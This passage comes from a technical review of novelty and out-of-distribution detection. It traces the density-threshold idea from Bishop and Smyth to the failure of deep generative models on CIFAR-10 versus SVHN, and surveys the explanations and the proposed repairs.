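*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* points out that finding a boundary is easier than estimating the density. The method does not have to model how the density varies inside the boundary, and the developer sets the false alarm rate directly. But a boundary does not provide the p(x) needed to calculate the probability that an input is novel, or to relate an error bar to the amount of nearby data.

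Smyth traces thresholding the input densities of known classes to a 1977 paper by Aitchison, Habbema and Kay on statistical discrimination, and also cites a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson. The statement in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop was the first to suggest generative models for the task is therefore wrong as a general claim about density thresholds.

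It is doubtful that Bishop was first, even for neural networks. For the details of his flat prior, Smyth refers to a technical report that he and Jeff Mellstrom published on 15 February 1993. Bishop presented his pipeline work in Brighton in late May of that year. Smyth also credits R. P. Lippmann with first suggesting that a density model be combined with a discriminative classifier. Publication dates do not show when each researcher had the idea, and Smyth and Bishop may well have worked independently.

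Bishop's more distinctive contribution was to use novelty to judge the reliability of another model's output, whereas Smyth, like Roberts and Tarassenko, wanted to detect the novel states themselves.

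## What happened when deep generative models supplied the density

Bishop's procedure depends on a good density model, and in the 1990s nobody had one for images. According to *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, he fitted his model to four classes of input, using 16 numbers per input, and it detected inputs from a fifth class. A colour photograph of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) recall in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that researchers long thought the density test unattainable for data as complex as images or audio.

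Deep generative models seemed to remove this obstacle. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a short hidden code and gives an approximate likelihood. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training makes the lists for the training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

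log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log density at z. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. The best of these models generated convincing new images, which suggested that they had learned p(x) well.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's proposal by name in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it failed. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. They reported results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

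New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over an image's 3,072 values, the gap of 1.075 comes to about 3,300 bits. Fewer bits mean higher density, so the density was higher for the SVHN images by a factor of about 2^3,300. A density threshold that accepted most of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted nearly all the SVHN images.

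A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, failed in the same way. Clothing averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and MNIST's handwritten digits averaged 1.833, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The gap is about 880 bits over an image's 784 pixels. PixelCNN and a VAE also gave higher likelihoods to images from a dataset they were not trained on. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. But a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods, so the failure ran in only one direction.

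Later work found the same problem with other kinds of data and models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports it for genomic sequences, where an unfamiliar sequence can get a high likelihood merely because it contains many of the letters G and C. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues reproduced it with a diffusion model, a newer type of model that generates images by removing noise step by step.

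Oddly, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though its density was higher there.

### High density with almost no probability

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an explanation. Probability depends on volume as well as density, so a region of very high density can hold almost no probability if it is small enough.

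A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how large the effect can be. The log density at distance r from the centre is r²/2 lower than at the centre. For a random sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values, so it averages 3,072. A typical sample therefore lies about 55 units from the centre, and its log density is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the maximum. The standard deviation of this shortfall is only about 39 nats, so nearly all samples fall in a thin shell, called the typical set, and in practice none comes near the centre. An input at the centre would still pass any density threshold, because the density is highest there.

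This explains how a model can give house numbers a high density without generating them. But the SVHN images were not near the centre of Glow's Gaussian. Their Gaussian log density was slightly lower than that of the photographs, and the volume term more than made up for it. Even moving to the centre would have raised their log density by only 1,536 nats, or about 2,200 of the 3,300 bits. The volume term isn't the whole cause either, because Nalisnick and colleagues also built a version of Glow where that term is the same for every image, and SVHN still had the higher density.

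"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (2018) attributed SVHN's higher density to the fact that it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with similar average pixel values but less variance. The variance is 11 to 21 per cent lower, depending on the colour channel. In a model that treated all pixel values as independent Gaussians, this would raise SVHN's average log density above CIFAR-10's by about 270 nats, or less than 400 bits. Lower variance would therefore produce a gap in the observed direction, but most of the gap probably comes from relations between pixels.

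Serrà and colleagues found that, more broadly, simple images get high likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. The noise's likelihood rose as they averaged it over larger blocks. Across all their data sets, the log-likelihood had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image. The compressed size alone, used as a novelty score, made nearly the same mistakes as the likelihood.

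Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that simple images vary in fewer independent directions, so a model can pack them into a region of very small volume. For example, a three-dimensional density might have two separate clumps. The first holds 99 per cent of the probability and has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third. The second holds 1 per cent and has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two. The density at the centre of the second clump is about ten times that at the centre of the first.

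This also explains the one-way failure. Complex images spread over more directions, so a model that gave them high density would also give them a lot of probability and would generate such images. Simple images, by contrast, can occupy a tiny volume. Dauncey and colleagues show that all of MNIST lies within a set of simple images that takes up only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images of that size. A model that put just 10⁻¹⁶ of its probability in that set would have an average density of 10¹⁰⁰ there, compared with 1 for a uniform distribution.

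### Whether a better model would help

Some researchers attributed the problem to the models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that a model of the wrong form should be expected to assign too high a density to images from outside the training distribution. Testing on held-out images from the training distribution will not reveal this error, just as an ordinary test set does not reveal a regression network's mistakes in regions with little data.

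*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) examined one such mismatch. Flows and VAEs usually start from a Gaussian, which has a single peak, while real data often form separate clusters. A smooth function cannot completely split one peak into two, so some density remains in the gap between the clusters. In a two-dimensional test, points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the real data's −3.25. With a two-peaked starting distribution, the gap's average fell to −40.11.

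The same change helped on images. It raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680 for a Glow model trained on trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. But models with a single peak still assigned the digits too high a likelihood when trained on trousers alone, even though the data then had only one cluster. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) likewise found that the problem was milder in some more flexible flows than in Glow and PixelCNN, but did not disappear.

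Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raised a deeper objection: a density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so the density falls wherever f spreads points apart. Take the standard normal example again, where the density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3. Now replace each value by the fraction of the distribution below it, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987. No information is lost, but the new variable is uniform and has density 1 everywhere. Neither a density threshold nor a test of typicality can now tell the two points apart.

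Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can rank the points by density in any order. With two or more inputs, it can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They note a similar problem with text, where the probabilities depend on how a developer splits the text into units.

Ordinary choices of coordinates can have large effects even when nobody is trying to defeat the detector. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value shifted the log density by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. That spread of 1.58 is larger than the 1.075 gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

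Zhang and colleagues, as Le Lan and Dinh report, dispute that a perfect model would fail. They assumed that the normal and foreign images do not overlap. A perfect model would then give the foreign images zero density in any coordinates, so the observed failure must be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap. This reply seems more relevant in practice, since the models in question spread some density over the whole space.

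### Attempts to repair the likelihood

Researchers compare novelty scores by AUROC, the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher score than a random normal one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The first four rows of the table come from *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which tested the methods on the same Glow models. The last row comes from Serrà and colleagues, who trained their own. CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but from 100 other classes.

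| Method | Novelty score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density threshold | −log p(x) | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| Typicality test | Distance of log p(x) from its training average | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| Likelihood ratio | log p_b(x) − log p(x), with p_b a background model | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| Density of states | Rarity of several model statistics together | 0.973 | 0.569 |
| Complexity correction | −log₂ p(x) minus compressed size | 0.950 | 0.736 |

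The typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick and colleagues designed it for batches of inputs that are all normal or all foreign. With a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, it detected 42 per cent of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones. Testing in batches could suit the input density monitoring that Paven recommended, but Bishop wanted to assess each input individually. The test also fails when two sets have similar likelihoods. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the likelihoods of portraits and CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped too closely for any threshold to separate them.

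The likelihood ratio compares the main model with a background model trained on corrupted copies of the data. Both models are meant to capture the background of an image, so subtracting the background model's log-likelihood from the main model's should leave the part specific to the training data. In principle, the ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same volume factor, which cancels. Bishop's threshold is the special case in which the background density is uniform, which is why it depends on the coordinates.

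The method's originators reported 0.912 for SVHN, but it reached only 0.064 in the replication with Glow, no better than the plain likelihood. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggests that the method may need an autoregressive model to separate background from content. A score based on disagreement within an ensemble of models did little better in the same comparison, reaching 0.143 for SVHN, although its originators had reported 1.000.

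The complexity correction is also a ratio, with a general-purpose image compressor as the background model. It subtracts the compressed size, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood. Simple images compress well, so they no longer pass merely because they are simple. However, the result depends on the compressor. With a Glow model trained on clothing, Serrà and colleagues separated MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.997 using FLIF, but only 0.493 using JPEG2000. Some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

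The density of states method measures several statistics of each image, which for Glow are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian term and the volume term. It fits a kernel density estimate to each statistic over the training data and flags images whose combined density is low. This is close to Bishop's original method, except that the density model takes three statistics as input instead of 3,072 pixel values. It can separate the portraits from the CIFAR-10 photographs because the two sets have similar log-likelihoods but different Gaussian and volume terms. But it can only detect novelty that changes the chosen statistics, and it did barely better than chance on CIFAR-100.

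*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) suggests, based on the success of a more general typicality test, that the failures do not necessarily mean the models are badly calibrated. The CIFAR-100 results are a reason for caution. A CIFAR-10 classifier must misclassify a tulip from CIFAR-100 because it has no tulip class, and none of these scores would reliably warn the user.

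### Density in a classifier's features

Another approach is to measure density in a more useful space. The last layers of a trained classifier turn an image into a list of features, h(x), from which the network computes the class. A developer can fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with mean μ_c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and use the squared distance to the nearest class as the novelty score:

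score(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little. Under a Gaussian, the log density falls by half the squared distance, so scoring by this distance is again a density test, but on the features h(x) instead of the input x. In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, a Mahalanobis method reached 0.991 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

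Bishop's method measured how unlike the training inputs an input was as a whole, while a feature score measures how unlike them it is in the respects the classifier has learned to use. This can be an advantage, because a background change that doesn't affect the features doesn't affect the output either. But the classifier learned its features to separate the known classes, and *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that such training may discard information needed to detect novelty. For example, if a network tells cats from dogs mainly by ear shape, the features of a fox with catlike ears could fall among those of the cats, giving it a low novelty score even though the network misclassifies it.

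Showing a classifier examples of foreign images during training can help. Serrà and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.933 on CIFAR-100 for a classifier trained this way, far above any score in the table. But the developer has to guess what novel inputs will look like, and the detector may do worse on kinds that differ from the examples.

### Recent tests and the question they answer

More recent detectors use information from inside the generative model instead of relying on its likelihood. Dauncey and colleagues estimate how much further training on an image would change the model's weights, using the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights in each layer. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-likelihood that does not depend on the weights, so the gradient stays the same. Their method outperformed the typicality test for most of the models and pairs of data sets they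 tried.

Kamkari and colleagues combine the likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions in which the model's density extends around the image, and accept the image only if both are high. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) write in *The Signal in the Noise* that the calculation this method requires for flows takes too much computation for the larger flows now in use.

Bomatter and colleagues work with these newer flows, which turn noise into an image through a continuous transformation. Running the transformation backwards on a normal image should give 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so a single image supplies enough numbers for a statistical test. They check whether the values follow a Gaussian distribution and whether neighbouring values are correlated, and flag the image if either result is unusual. Setting the false alarm rate requires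 only normal images. In their experiments, this method consistently beat the likelihood, the typicality test and the density of states method at telling data sets apart.

However, the method is not guaranteed to detect foreign images. Le Lan and Dinh's swapping result implies that another flow could fit the data perfectly and still map a given foreign image to ordinary noise. The test works to the extent that flows trained in practice happen not to do this.

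High scores can also reflect how the researchers prepared the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector had apparently been detecting the blur.

In 2025, Li and colleagues made the more basic criticism that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognize inputs from outside them, so scores based on its confidence or features don't measure whether an input is novel. Scores based on density are also limited because no test can beat chance against every possible kind of novelty, a point Le Lan and Dinh attribute to Zhang and colleagues. Novel inputs could fall entirely inside whatever region a detector accepts.

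The usual benchmarks also measure whether a detector can tell which dataset an image came from, not whether the classifier's output is wrong. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially degraded CIFAR-10 photos that Bomatter and colleagues also used, a detector gets credit for flagging a slightly blurred photo of a dog even if the classifier still labels it correctly, but no credit for flagging a sharp one that the classifier mistakes for a cat.
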